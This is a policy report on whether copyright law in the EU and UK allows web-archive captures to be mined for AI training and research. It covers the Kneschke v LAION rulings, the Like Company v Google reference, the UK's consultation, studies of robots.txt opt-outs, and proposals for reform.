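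LAION began with a list of image addresses and descriptions from Common Crawl. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded each image from the site that hosted it and used software to discard images that did not match their descriptions well. Its dataset contained the addresses and descriptions of the remaining images, but not the images themselves. One of the downloads was a watermarked photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. Kneschke asked the Regional Court in Hamburg to stop LAION from copying the photograph to make training datasets.

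The court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. LAION had copied the photograph without permission, so it needed an exception. It could not rely on the one for temporary technical copies, because it had deliberately downloaded the files in order to analyse them, and they disappeared afterwards only because LAION had programmed their deletion. But the court accepted that LAION could rely on the German version of Article 3, and gave three reasons:

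- Comparing a picture with its description yields information about a correlation, so it is data mining.
- Scientific research includes preparatory work, such as building a dataset from which others may later learn something.
- LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies went on to use it.

Kneschke had argued that LAION's statutes mentioned only promoting research, and that it worked closely with commercial AI companies. The court's broad view of research may not settle the question, because EU legislation contains little formal definition of scientific research, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more*.

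The third reason would also help Common Crawl, which gives its data away to companies too. But Common Crawl publishes the pages themselves, whereas LAION published links. German law lets researchers share their copies with a limited circle of people working on the same project, which is much narrower than letting anyone download them.

### When a machine can read a reservation

Kneschke also argued that the stock agency had reserved the right to mine. Since at least January 2021, its terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. LAION replied that the agency could not have meant this as a reservation under the German provision, because the provision did not yet exist, and that an American company was unlikely to have had German law in mind.

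The first court did not need to decide whether the clause was valid, because an owner cannot opt out of mining for research. It nevertheless suggested that the clause probably was, since language models can process ordinary prose.

Hamburg's Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but took the opposite view of the clause, holding that LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as Article 3. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, this was the first ruling in an AI case to examine in detail what makes a reservation machine-readable. The court held that software must be able to interpret the text well enough to skip the reserved content automatically. The agency's clause did not mention data mining, so a program would have had to work out that it covered mining.

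The court judged the clause by the technology available when LAION made the download. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that Kneschke had to prove that tools able to interpret such terms reliably were widely available in late 2021, and failed. Bird & Bird and Kluwer Copyright Blog note that the same clause might count as a reservation today. The judgment therefore helps LAION much more than it would help a company that started crawling in 2026.

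Courts elsewhere have not agreed on what makes a reservation machine-readable. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice, which is close to the view taken in Hamburg. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban on a public policy page, which comes close to treating any text on the web as machine-readable. Neither case concerned AI training, and the LAION case did not quite concern it either, because LAION had used the photographs to check descriptions with an existing model.

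Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had examined one image and one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a model example of mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the German news site Zeitgeistish, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. A referral would probably delay the final answer by more than a year.

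### A Hungarian news site against Google

The EU's Court of Justice already has one case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, says that Google trained the Gemini chatbot on its articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the right that Article 15 of the same directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

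A court in Budapest sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice's largest regular panel, the Grand Chamber, heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court on the case, delivered his opinion on 3 November. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. They have not yet set a date for judgment.

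According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, Advocate General Szpunar saw grounds for declining the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered the questions anyway for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 generally permits copying protected works to train language models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

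*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site for software professionals, reports that the exception does not allow developers to collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or to get around technical protection. Developers must also respect reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to make one, along with Google-Extended, a name site owners can use in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI uses. Even a sentence in the terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. That would bring EU law close to what the Hamburg appeal court implied about reservations made today.

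Szpunar's advice on chatbots' answers is stricter. Gemini can search the web for current pages and answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He would find an infringement if the chatbot got to an article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if the answer repeated the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needed the original. Anyone may retell the facts. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to this use, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

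Like Company may still lose because of the example it gave. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's answer described a 25-metre pool and the worries of local critics, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar did not think this answer met the test for infringement.

The press publishers' right helps little against a chatbot that uses old archived articles. It lasts for two years, counted from 1 January after publication, and does not cover anything published before 6 June 2019. For older articles, a publisher has to rely on ordinary copyright.

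It is also unclear how the first test would apply to an archive. A chatbot that takes a subscriber-only article from the Wayback Machine has not evaded the newspaper's paywall, and the archive's crawler may not have evaded it either if the server sent the full text to every visitor. An archive that deliberately bypasses paywalls looks much more like the illegal sources that Szpunar describes.

### A new reservation and an old capture

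Suppose an archive captured a newspaper article on 3 March 2019, the month before the directive was adopted, when nobody could yet make a reservation under it. The newspaper adds a reservation to its robots.txt in 2023, and an AI company downloads the archive's copy in 2026. No European court seems to have decided whether the reservation binds the company.

The wording of Article 4 suggests that the newspaper's reservation applies to mining the archived page, even though the archive copied it earlier. The exception permits the copying done for mining, which in this example happens in 2026, after the newspaper has reserved the right. The archive made its own copy in 2019 for another purpose, and the lawfulness of that copy does not extend to the company's. The Hamburg appeal court also relied on the date of the download, but only to decide what software could read at the time.

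A company could answer that the newspaper did not reserve its rights in an appropriate way, because robots.txt stays on the newspaper's site. On this view, owners who want to reserve rights over copies held elsewhere need a signal that travels with the article or a public register. But the capture records the article's original address, so the company can easily look up the newspaper's current robots.txt. A provider that the AI Act requires to identify reservations with state-of-the-art technology would also struggle to justify not checking.

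The check stops working when the newspaper no longer exists, because its domain may lead nowhere or belong to someone else. A new owner's robots.txt is not a reservation by the rightsholder. If nobody has reserved the rights, Article 4 lets the company mine the article. A closed paper's work may therefore be easier to use lawfully than that of a paper still in business, unless the former owner has reserved its rights somewhere else.

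Old captures can also contain reservations that software could not interpret when the archive made the copies. For example, a site's terms of use from 2015 may forbid all automated copying in plain English. By the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning, such a ban was not machine-readable in 2021 but may be now, because a language model can read it. If the archive also captured the terms page, a company that processes the collection in 2026 has the ban in its own files.

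The position is less clear for a company that downloaded the article before the newspaper made its reservation. The download was lawful, and the company may keep the file for as long as the mining requires. The directive does not specify whether a later reservation cuts that period short. New training runs usually involve new copies, so a cautious company would check again for a reservation before each one. The directive does not require the company to retrain a model it has already finished.

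The duty to check falls on whoever relies on the exception, usually the AI company and not the archive. In the LAION appeal, the judges ruled that the owner must prove that the reservation was machine-readable and the user must prove that it complied, according to heise online's *AI Training*. Storing pages is not mining, so an archive has to check under Article 4 only if it mines the pages itself and does not qualify for the research exception.

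Neither the directive nor the AI Act requires an archive to pass on rights reservations with its files. Developers who filter a crawl for training can also lose them before a company sees the data. Common Crawl voluntarily fills part of this gap with a registry of opt-out requests, which developers have little excuse to ignore.

Rightsholders cannot opt out of the Article 3 exception for university researchers and national libraries, so Sweden's national library could disregard the reservations they sent it. But the exception requires lawful access, and if a newspaper blocks the Wayback Machine's crawler, there is no copy there for a university to mine.

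### The EU's review

The directive required the European Commission to review it no earlier than June 2026. The Commission first asked for evidence to help it assess possible changes, then held a targeted consultation on copyright, creativity and innovation in the autumn. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, urged the Commission in June not to narrow either mining exception for generative AI. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open licences of the same name, complains in *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, that uncertainty about Articles 3 and 4 is already harming public-interest research, that there is no agreed standard for opting out, and that tools such as robots.txt are ignored.

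Its requests include an EU register of opt-outs and permission for researchers to publish the datasets they mine, so that others can repeat their work. The register would help a company check an old capture whose original site has gone. Permission to publish would do more for archives, because Article 3 does not currently cover publication. Rightsholders are likely to oppose it, since anyone could then use a published dataset for something other than research.

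The Commission appears not to have proposed any change to the directive by early December 2026. If it waits for the Like Company judgment, it may learn whether the court agrees that training falls under Article 4. But if the court follows Szpunar and declines to answer the training questions, that point will stay open until another case arrives, perhaps from the German court hearing Kneschke's appeal.

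### Section 29A in the United Kingdom

The UK's exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source unless that is impractical. Contract terms that forbid such copying, including a publisher's terms of use, have no effect.

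Section 29A is broader than Article 3 in one way. It depends on the purpose of the copying rather than the type of institution, so an independent scholar can use it. But a researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission, or use it for anything but the research. Section 29A therefore gives archives no basis for supplying pages in bulk. A British university can mine pages it collects from the Wayback Machine but cannot share them, so another university that wants to check the findings must collect the pages again.

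A company training a commercial model cannot use section 29A. The UK has no equivalent of Article 4, so the company needs a licence or must do its copying in another country. In 2022 the government announced plans for an exception that would allow mining for any purpose, without an opt-out. It dropped the plans the next year after protests from the music industry and others.

### The four options and what followed

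In December 2024 a new government opened another consultation, which ran until 25 February 2025. It set out four options:

- **Option 0** left the law as it was.
- **Option 1** strengthened copyright so that developers would need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2** introduced a broad data mining exception.
- **Option 3** introduced a data mining exception with an opt-out for rightsholders, along with rules on transparency.

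The government preferred option 3, which resembled the EU's Article 4 combined with the AI Act's duties. Option 2 would have changed the most for archived pages, since a company with lawful access to a capture could have mined it even if the newspaper objected. Option 3 would have raised the same problem as the EU rules, that a publisher may reserve its rights after a page has been captured.

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online survey and the rest by email. Most came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many followed templates circulated by campaigning organisations, so the total reflects each side's success in mobilising supporters as much as public opinion. Most respondents rejected option 3. Creators thought the opt-out unworkable and feared that their work would lose value, while some AI developers and researchers objected that the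 option would still be stricter than the law in competing countries.

While the consultation was open, Parliament was also debating copyright and AI in a data bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act required ministers to report on the subject. In the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, they wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". They did not choose another option, and promised not to change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would serve both the economy and the public.

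Their main reason was a lack of evidence. They could not tell whether a new exception would bring much AI development to the UK, since most training is likely to take place wherever the law is most permissive. They were also unsure how an exception would affect the growing market for licences. Lawsuits abroad, mostly in the United States, could change what counts as permissive.

The UK government left open the possibility of a narrower exception for science and research. This exception could matter more for web archives than the plan the government dropped, if it let researchers share what they mine or work with companies. It would not by itself widen access to the UK Web Archive, because the legal deposit regulations, not section 29A, confine readers to the libraries' terminals. Parliament would also have to change those regulations.

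The government also declined to intervene in the licensing market for now. It plans to work with the industry to develop good practice on transparency, and to keep reviewing whether technical standards for opting out need regulation. Some respondents wanted British copyright law to apply to models trained abroad, but the government proposed only to keep monitoring other countries' laws and court rulings. No bill to widen or replace section 29A appears to have followed by December 2026.

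## Arguments for and against opening web archives to AI research

European and British copyright law gives universities more freedom to mine archived pages than it gives companies, but the public argument about archives seldom makes that distinction. "AI" covers at least three uses, and most of the arguments fit one of them much better than the others. People on both sides still talk about it as a single use.

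Some researchers use AI tools to study the web. A historian might have a language model sort 100,000 home pages from 1999 by topic, or find every article that a newspaper reworded after publication. Other researchers study the models themselves, often by training several on different text and comparing them, as the Norwegian team did to find out how useful newspapers and novels were as training data. This takes billions of words, but nobody outside the laboratory needs to use the models. Training commercial models takes the same text in the same quantity. An archive's staff cannot tell which of these purposes a request for a million pages serves.

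### The public-good argument

Supporters of open archives often call them a public good. More carefully put, their argument is that reading an archived page does not use it up. A thousand researchers can analyse a capture from 3 March 2019, and it is still there for the next one. Making the capture cost something, but each further use costs very little, so turning away a researcher with a worthwhile question loses the benefit of the research and saves almost nothing. In the strict economic sense, a public good must also be something nobody can be kept from using, like street lighting, and archives can easily restrict access to their files. The argument therefore shows that closing archives loses benefits, but not that archives must be open.

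Even a small burden on a web archive can matter, as it did for the readers who could not open the Wayback Machine in September 2026. A harder objection to answer is that a newspaper will struggle to sell its back catalogue to people who can already get it free.

A shared crawl also reduces the load on websites. If fifty universities each wanted two billion pages, site owners would have to serve a hundred billion requests, whereas Common Crawl requests the pages once. This is a good argument for research but a weaker one for AI companies, which still run their own crawlers because they want fresher and fuller copies than a monthly sample contains. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of the crawler requests that analysts can classify come from bots with several purposes. A company whose search crawler already visits a site can collect training text on the same visit, so a shared crawl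 would not save the site much.

Open archives also help researchers who can't afford to pay for data. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that latecomers might have to pay more for resources that early entrants had already secured. Norway pays 45 million kroner a year for one country's newspapers, which few universities could afford. A shared crawl lets them do research without paying that much. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers took their web text, in 1,811 languages, from filtered versions of Common Crawl.

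Critics can answer that a university also pays for its computers, so this is a case for cheaper licences rather than free copies. Open files also help the largest companies at least as much as small laboratories, because those companies have the machines to use them. If the aim is to help those who cannot pay, giving access to particular researchers makes more sense than giving it to everyone.

Outsiders also need open datasets to check what models learn from. *The Washington Post* could examine C4 because it is public, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4's training data. Auditing an open dataset does not reveal what a company put into a closed one, and requiring companies to disclose their sources would address that better. But open datasets allow experiments, since a researcher can remove part of the data, train the model again and see what changed. This argument supports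 research on models but not commercial training.

Archives also hold text from before chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of more than five million pages, that AI had written at least some of the text on nearly a quarter of pages by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on several detection tools and corrected for their known error rates. A live page may have been edited since the date it shows, but a capture from 2019 cannot contain text a chatbot wrote in 2026. This makes archived copies useful to linguists and to anyone who needs a clean baseline for an experiment on models.

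It matters less to a company, because old text goes out of date and good new text still exists. The growth in AI text came mostly from pages that few others link to, while .gov and .edu sites and the best-connected pages had much less of it. A developer who sticks to prominent sites can probably still collect mostly human writing, if those sites allow it.

### What refusals have done to open datasets

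Prominent sites are the most likely to refuse. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, measured the first wave of refusals, which raised the blocked share of large web datasets from almost none to more than 5% in a year. The study covered the 2,000 sites that had supplied the most text to each of three training datasets derived from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), plus 10,000 random sites that appeared in all three. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to read each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

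The researchers counted text as blocked if its site blocked at least one of seven organisations, including Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. News sites changed most. Among the large sources, the share of news text from sites that fully banned at least one crawler rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

These percentages overstate what archives would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sources, 25.9% of the text came from sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3% from sites that blocked Common Crawl, and 3.2% from sites that blocked the Internet Archive. The pages were already in the datasets, so the loss affects later crawls.

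A lopsided dataset may be worse than a smaller one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files in September 2025 from the million sites that Chrome users visit most. About a tenth of these sites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, as did a quarter of the top thousand. They also looked at 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets' politics and accuracy. Of the outlets it calls neutral, 58% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. So did 55.4% of outlets rated high for accuracy and 3.7% of those rated low.

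It is harder to say whether blocking has already tilted training data. In FineWeb, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These percentages presumably cover only sites whose audiences the researchers could classify, since partisan sites cannot make up nearly a third of the English web. The share from outlets with a high accuracy rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rightly do not claim that blocking caused the shift. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so more than half of the period had passed before most refusals began. The researchers also tested whether the text had become less educational, using the scoring model behind FineWeb's educational subset, and found no decline.

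*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) suggests an even wider gap between good and bad sources. It used the same ratings website to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 that spread misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In Internet Archive snapshots, the share for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

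However, robots.txt is only a request, and the researchers also tested how servers responded. They counted the sites that answered an ordinary request for their home page but then refused one made under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. These made up 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites, so the large gap in the robots.txt files did not appear in the servers' responses, at least for this crawler. A smaller gap remained when counting only sites that also refused an older Anthropic name, 16.9% of the reputable sites against 9.8% of the misinformation sites. A crawler may therefore collect less misinformation than the robots.txt files alone suggest. Both studies depend on one website's judgements of mostly English-language outlets, and neither could examine a company's private training data.

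Most ordinary websites do not refuse AI use of their pages. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share with an opt-out from AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) found a training crawler blocked on 3.2% of 569 sites of business-software and finance start-ups, and an AI search crawler on only 0.5%. They run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and they say their figures do not describe the web at large. Start-ups want people to find them, so it is not surprising that few block these crawlers.

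Lawenda also found that studies that take their list of sites from Common Crawl underestimate the share of sites that opt out. In a random sample drawn from Slovakia's public register of all its domains, 4.30% of working sites opted out, but only 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list did. The rate is about a third lower on the list because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets onto it.

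### Whether models miss the refused text

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the sort of experiment that open datasets make possible. They removed from FineWeb's educational subset every site whose robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the full version and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens each. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full version averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the reduced version averaged 42.8. A third model, trained without text from any of 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6.

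Removing the refusing sites lowered the share of documents that contained a long passage matching *The New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%, partly because other sites republish news. The model trained without the refusing sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead. In a separate test, adding refusing medical sites back late in training raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0.

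The result is useful, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might lose more. Both models scored 32% on a well-known test with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25%, so they had little knowledge to lose. In Norway's experiment, which used larger models, newspapers improved the average score by about 6%, although longer training may explain part of that. Both results may be right, because English has enough websites that most facts in a newspaper also appear elsewhere, and Norwegian has too few for that.

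If the English result holds, AI companies could honour refusals with little loss in model performance, which weakens the claims that they need everything and that refusals are ruining research on models. The damage to studying the web is clearer, because a historian who wants to know what a newspaper published cannot substitute a blog that repeats the same facts. In a small example, Fan and colleagues used the Internet Archive's API to trace when large sites began blocking AI crawlers, and had to leave out *The Guardian* because they could not get its pages that way.

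### Consent, and data that leaks

The main argument against opening archives to AI research is that the owners of archived pages did not consent to it. Someone who let a library copy a page in 2009 agreed at most to people reading it later, and could not have agreed to a use that hardly anyone had imagined. Many owners who now state a preference treat archiving and AI training differently. Among sites that blocked at least one of the organisations that Longpre and colleagues tracked, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 83.4% blocked Common Crawl, but only 32.3% blocked the Internet Archive. Some of these owners may not have thought of the Archive, but it is reasonable to suppose that others were willing to have their pages archived but not used to train a chatbot.

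This is a strong objection to commercial training but a weak one to studying the web, because historians have never needed an author's consent to analyse published work. Such analysis is a large part of what archives are for. Research on models falls somewhere in between, probably closer to historical study if the models are used only for research.

Supporters of access can also question how well anyone knows what owners want. Lawenda traced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list to settings that software companies had switched on for their customers. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which refuses AI training by default. Shoptet appears to have introduced this default in August or September 2026. Many shopkeepers presumably never considered the matter. But millions of owners who have refused nothing have presumably not considered it either, so their silence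 is no better evidence of agreement.

A more practical answer is to apply a site's current refusal of AI crawlers to older copies of its pages. The *Apertus* team collected robots.txt files in January 2025 for up to two million of the sites that had supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If the team could not get a robots.txt file, it treated the site as allowing AI crawlers. The method therefore cannot protect sites that have disappeared, the ones for which an archive matters most.

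Critics also doubt that data released for research will be used only for research. Common Crawl, for example, started as a resource for researchers and small companies and became the main source of GPT-3's training text. The usual answer is to keep the text on the archive's computers and let researchers take away only results, as the French guide requires. This works well for historians of the web, who need counts and examples rather than a copy of the collection. It works less well when the result is a model, because companies can use the model if the researchers publish it, and nobody else can test it if they don't. The researchers could publish only their code and scores, but another team would need the same access to repeat the work.

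### Money for journalism

The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) describes the money that publishers hope to earn from AI companies for their back catalogues. That money could pay for reporting. Free copies in an archive weaken publishers' bargaining position, even if they never objected to archiving. Newspapers whose back catalogue is the main thing they have left to sell would be hurt most.

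The best reply is that AI companies may value news mainly for uses other than training. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sources, yet fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations that Longpre and colleagues sampled seemed to be about news. The experiment by Fan and colleagues also supports this view. If companies mostly pay for legal safety and for the right to use today's stories to answer questions, an archive of old captures threatens little of what publishers earn from them.

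The evidence for this reply is thin because the conversations came from a free service on a site for AI developers in 2023 and early 2024, and people may well ask different things now. Publishers can also point out that companies do not usually sign contracts for text they have no use for. The objection is much weaker against universities, although a university that mines captures for free may be avoiding a database subscription its library would otherwise buy.

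### Personal data and deleted pages

People who delete a page usually want it gone. An archive can hide its copy on request, but nobody can reliably remove a page from a model that has trained on it. The *Apertus* developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in their web text with placeholders. Names, illnesses and family quarrels follow no fixed pattern, so a search for patterns misses them. The developers also left about 2% of tokens out of the calculation from which the model learns, which makes the model less likely to recite a passage word for word.

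Unlike the other objections, the privacy objection applies strongly to studying the web. The Wayback Machine has no full-text search, so an embarrassing forum post from 2003 is private mainly because nobody will come across it. A researcher with a copy of the whole forum could use a language model to list every member who mentioned a diagnosis. Universities have established safeguards, such as ethics review and publishing only totals. Lawenda, for example, replaced the domain names in the Slovak sample with codes before releasing the data. A company that trains a model on the same forum doesn't need an ethics committee's approval, though data protection law may still apply.

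### The tolerance that archives depend on

Website owners who tolerate archiving today may stop if they come to see archives as a source of data for AI companies. Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine already calls the service "collateral damage" in the conflict between AI companies and publishers, according to the Internet Archive. Blocking figures from 2024 support this worry. Sites that blocked at least one AI organisation blocked Common Crawl, which gives its files to anyone, more than twice as often as the Internet Archive, which withholds most of its files.

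But restricting access has not protected the Internet Archive. Hundreds of newspapers have blocked it since, although no publisher has publicly shown that an AI company took its articles from the archive. An archive that also shuts out researchers may lose the benefit of their work without persuading newspapers to unblock it.

A supervised service that releases only results should worry publishers least, because the articles stay in the archive. But publishers cannot use robots.txt to refuse commercial training while still allowing historical research, so an archive that opens its files for one use risks losing the pages for every use.

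## Proposals for lawful AI use of archived copies

A publisher that can only accept or refuse a whole archive has a strong reason to refuse, so most reform proposals try to separate the uses publishers object to from the rest. Such a proposal must specify who may process archived pages, for what purpose and where, and what users may take away. It must also specify whether the rules cover every capture or only those made before the owner objected, and whether owners can refuse or receive payment.

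These decisions depend on one another. A publisher has little reason to care who the users are if they can take away only word counts, but if they can take the full text, the publisher's protection depends almost entirely on who they are and what they promise to do with it.

Suppose the Wayback Machine captured a local newspaper's article in 2015, when anyone could read it free on the paper's site. In 2025 the paper told archives' crawlers to stay away but did not ask the Internet Archive to hide its old captures. In 2026 a European university lab and a European company both want the article and a million others like it. The lab wants to study how local papers covered their councils and to train a small language model on the text. The company wants to train a chatbot to sell.

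Under present EU law, the lab can probably mine the page even if the newspaper objects, and the company can do so unless the newspaper has reserved its rights. The 2025 block may not count as a reservation, because a robots.txt rule that names only archives' crawlers disallows archiving but doesn't cover mining by anyone else.

Four kinds of proposal would change what the lab and the company can do. Two of them, wider research exceptions and machine-readable signals, would apply to web pages as well as books. Libraries have developed the other two, secure computing environments and shared corpora, mainly for books.

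### A wider research exception

COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) contains the most detailed request for a change in EU law. COMMUNIA, a network of activists and researchers who campaign for the public domain, sent it to the European Commission in June. The network wants one research exception that works the same way in every member state and covers making works available to others as well as copying them. Independent researchers could use it too. Researchers could share material with collaborators or with anyone checking their results, and no contract could take that right away. Twenty of the 27 member states currently let researchers share copyrighted material in some form.

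COMMUNIA also wants the law to state that training an AI model is data mining, and that research organisations and heritage institutions may publish datasets and model weights under open licences without losing the research exception. It argues that public funders often expect AI projects to publish their results openly, and an open licence lets companies use those results. Developers who fear that this disqualifies them from the research exception rely instead on the general exception, which lets copyright owners refuse.

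Two of COMMUNIA's other requests could matter more to archives than to labs. The first would exempt heritage institutions from damages if they reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, which would help an organisation that holds pages from millions of owners and cannot check them all. The second would give them an enforceable right to get past technical barriers that stop them using an exception. An archive might use that right against a newspaper's server block, at least to collect pages for research. But COMMUNIA never mentions web archives, so it is unclear whether it intends this.

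*Mine your own business* (de Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief, makes a more modest proposal that is closer to the subject of this report. It recommends official guidance that "lawful access" includes access through legal deposit. Members of a student-run law and policy lab at the University of Amsterdam wrote it in a project with Stichting Internet Archive, a Dutch foundation. They interviewed universities, publishers and the National Library of the Netherlands, which did not know whether a right to read something on its premises includes a right to mine it. The guidance would settle that question for national web archives, although national law could still require the text to stay on the premises.

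The brief also argues that a paywall probably counts as a technical protection that researchers may not get around, but that robots.txt does not, because it cannot control access. If it is unclear whether an owner agreed to a page being online, the brief would let researchers, but not companies, mine the page unless it is obviously illegal. The 2015 capture fits this case because the newspaper published the article itself but never agreed to the archive's copy, so the lab could use it with some confidence but the company could not.

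The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE) would apply the same rules to labs and companies. In its response to the UK government's consultation, it backed a broad mining exception for any purpose, on the principle that "the right to read is the right to mine". The only condition would be legal access, which EARE says includes reading something on the internet. It argues that separating commercial from non-commercial research makes little sense when universities and companies share funding and staff. It also opposes opt-outs, arguing that text that owners withhold often goes unused and earns them nothing.

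EARE also rejects collective licensing. It mainly fears that a collecting society could reserve rights for a whole sector, including owners it does not represent, so that every developer would need a licence. *Permission to Learn*, by the think tank Onward, supports the same broad exception and argues that licences would bring creators little because any single work adds so little to a model. That is probably true of one article, but the argument is less convincing for a whole country's newspapers, for which Norway has agreed to pay every year.

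Libraries have backed a more general statement. Internet Archive's *Four Digital Rights For Protecting Memory Institutions Online* (2024) calls for legal rights to collect digital materials, preserve them, give controlled access to them, and share or transfer them between institutions. In the version published by Our Future Memory (2025), the campaign behind the statement, controlled access includes "advanced research techniques", which presumably include data mining. The American Library Association and the main associations of research libraries in the United States and Canada have joined the campaign (Internet Archive, *ALA, ARL, and CARL Join the Fight to Defend Our Future Memory*, 2025). The open-access coalition SPARC joined later (Internet Archive, *SPARC and Curationist Join Widening Effort to Protect Our Future Memory*, 2026), as did the EveryLibrary Institute, a library advocacy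 group (Internet Archive, *EveryLibrary Institute Joins the Our Future Memory Coalition*, 2026).

The Internet Archive describes the statement as demanding "nothing new". Whether this is true for web archives depends on how one reads the right to collect, which covers digitisation, purchase and "other legal means". American courts have not settled whether crawling a site without permission is a legal means. The right to transfer collections is clearer, and would let the Internet Archive pass its 2015 captures to the lab's own university library.

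### What publishers object to

De Bruijn and colleagues interviewed the science publisher Elsevier and the Dutch media industry's federation, Mediafederatie. Both accept a research exception in principle but object to losing control of what happens to the works afterwards. They say it is practically impossible to find out whether a particular work was used to train a model, so an owner who suspects misuse cannot prove it. They also find it hard to tell who counts as a research organisation, and they see AI training datasets as something they could sell. Several interviewees said they would not have supported the 2019 exception if they had known about generative AI.

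The Mediafederatie wants owners to be able to opt out of mining for research, or at least set conditions on it, with penalties for anyone who ignores them. It also wants researchers to disclose what they mine. Universities reply that an opt-out would defeat the purpose of the exception. Paul Keller, a copyright policy expert whom the lab also interviewed, accepts disclosure to help others repeat experiments, but not to control researchers.

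Publishers already restrict text and data mining for research, although EU law makes contractual bans on it unenforceable. A 2024 study of 100 contracts, cited in the brief, found that only 9 permitted mining. The rest prohibited it, restricted it or were unclear. Libraries often don't know their rights well enough to object.

De Bruijn and colleagues call the publishers' fears about AI mostly unfounded because commercial training falls outside the research exception, and because the exception lets researchers copy works but not publish them. Their brief calls this second limit an additional failsafe. COMMUNIA's proposal would remove it, because the lab could then publish its million articles and the company could download them. The company would still need its own legal basis for training, and a valid reservation by the newspaper would still bind it. But the newspaper would have to discover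 the training before it could object, and publishers say they cannot do that.

In return, COMMUNIA proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information and offered in the EU. The money would go into a fund for heritage institutions, scientific repositories and public-interest projects. COMMUNIA states that the levy is not meant to compensate for individual acts of copying. A national web archive could plausibly receive some of this money, but the local newspaper whose article it holds would probably get nothing, so the levy would not satisfy a publisher that wants to be paid for its own work.

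### Analysis inside a secure environment

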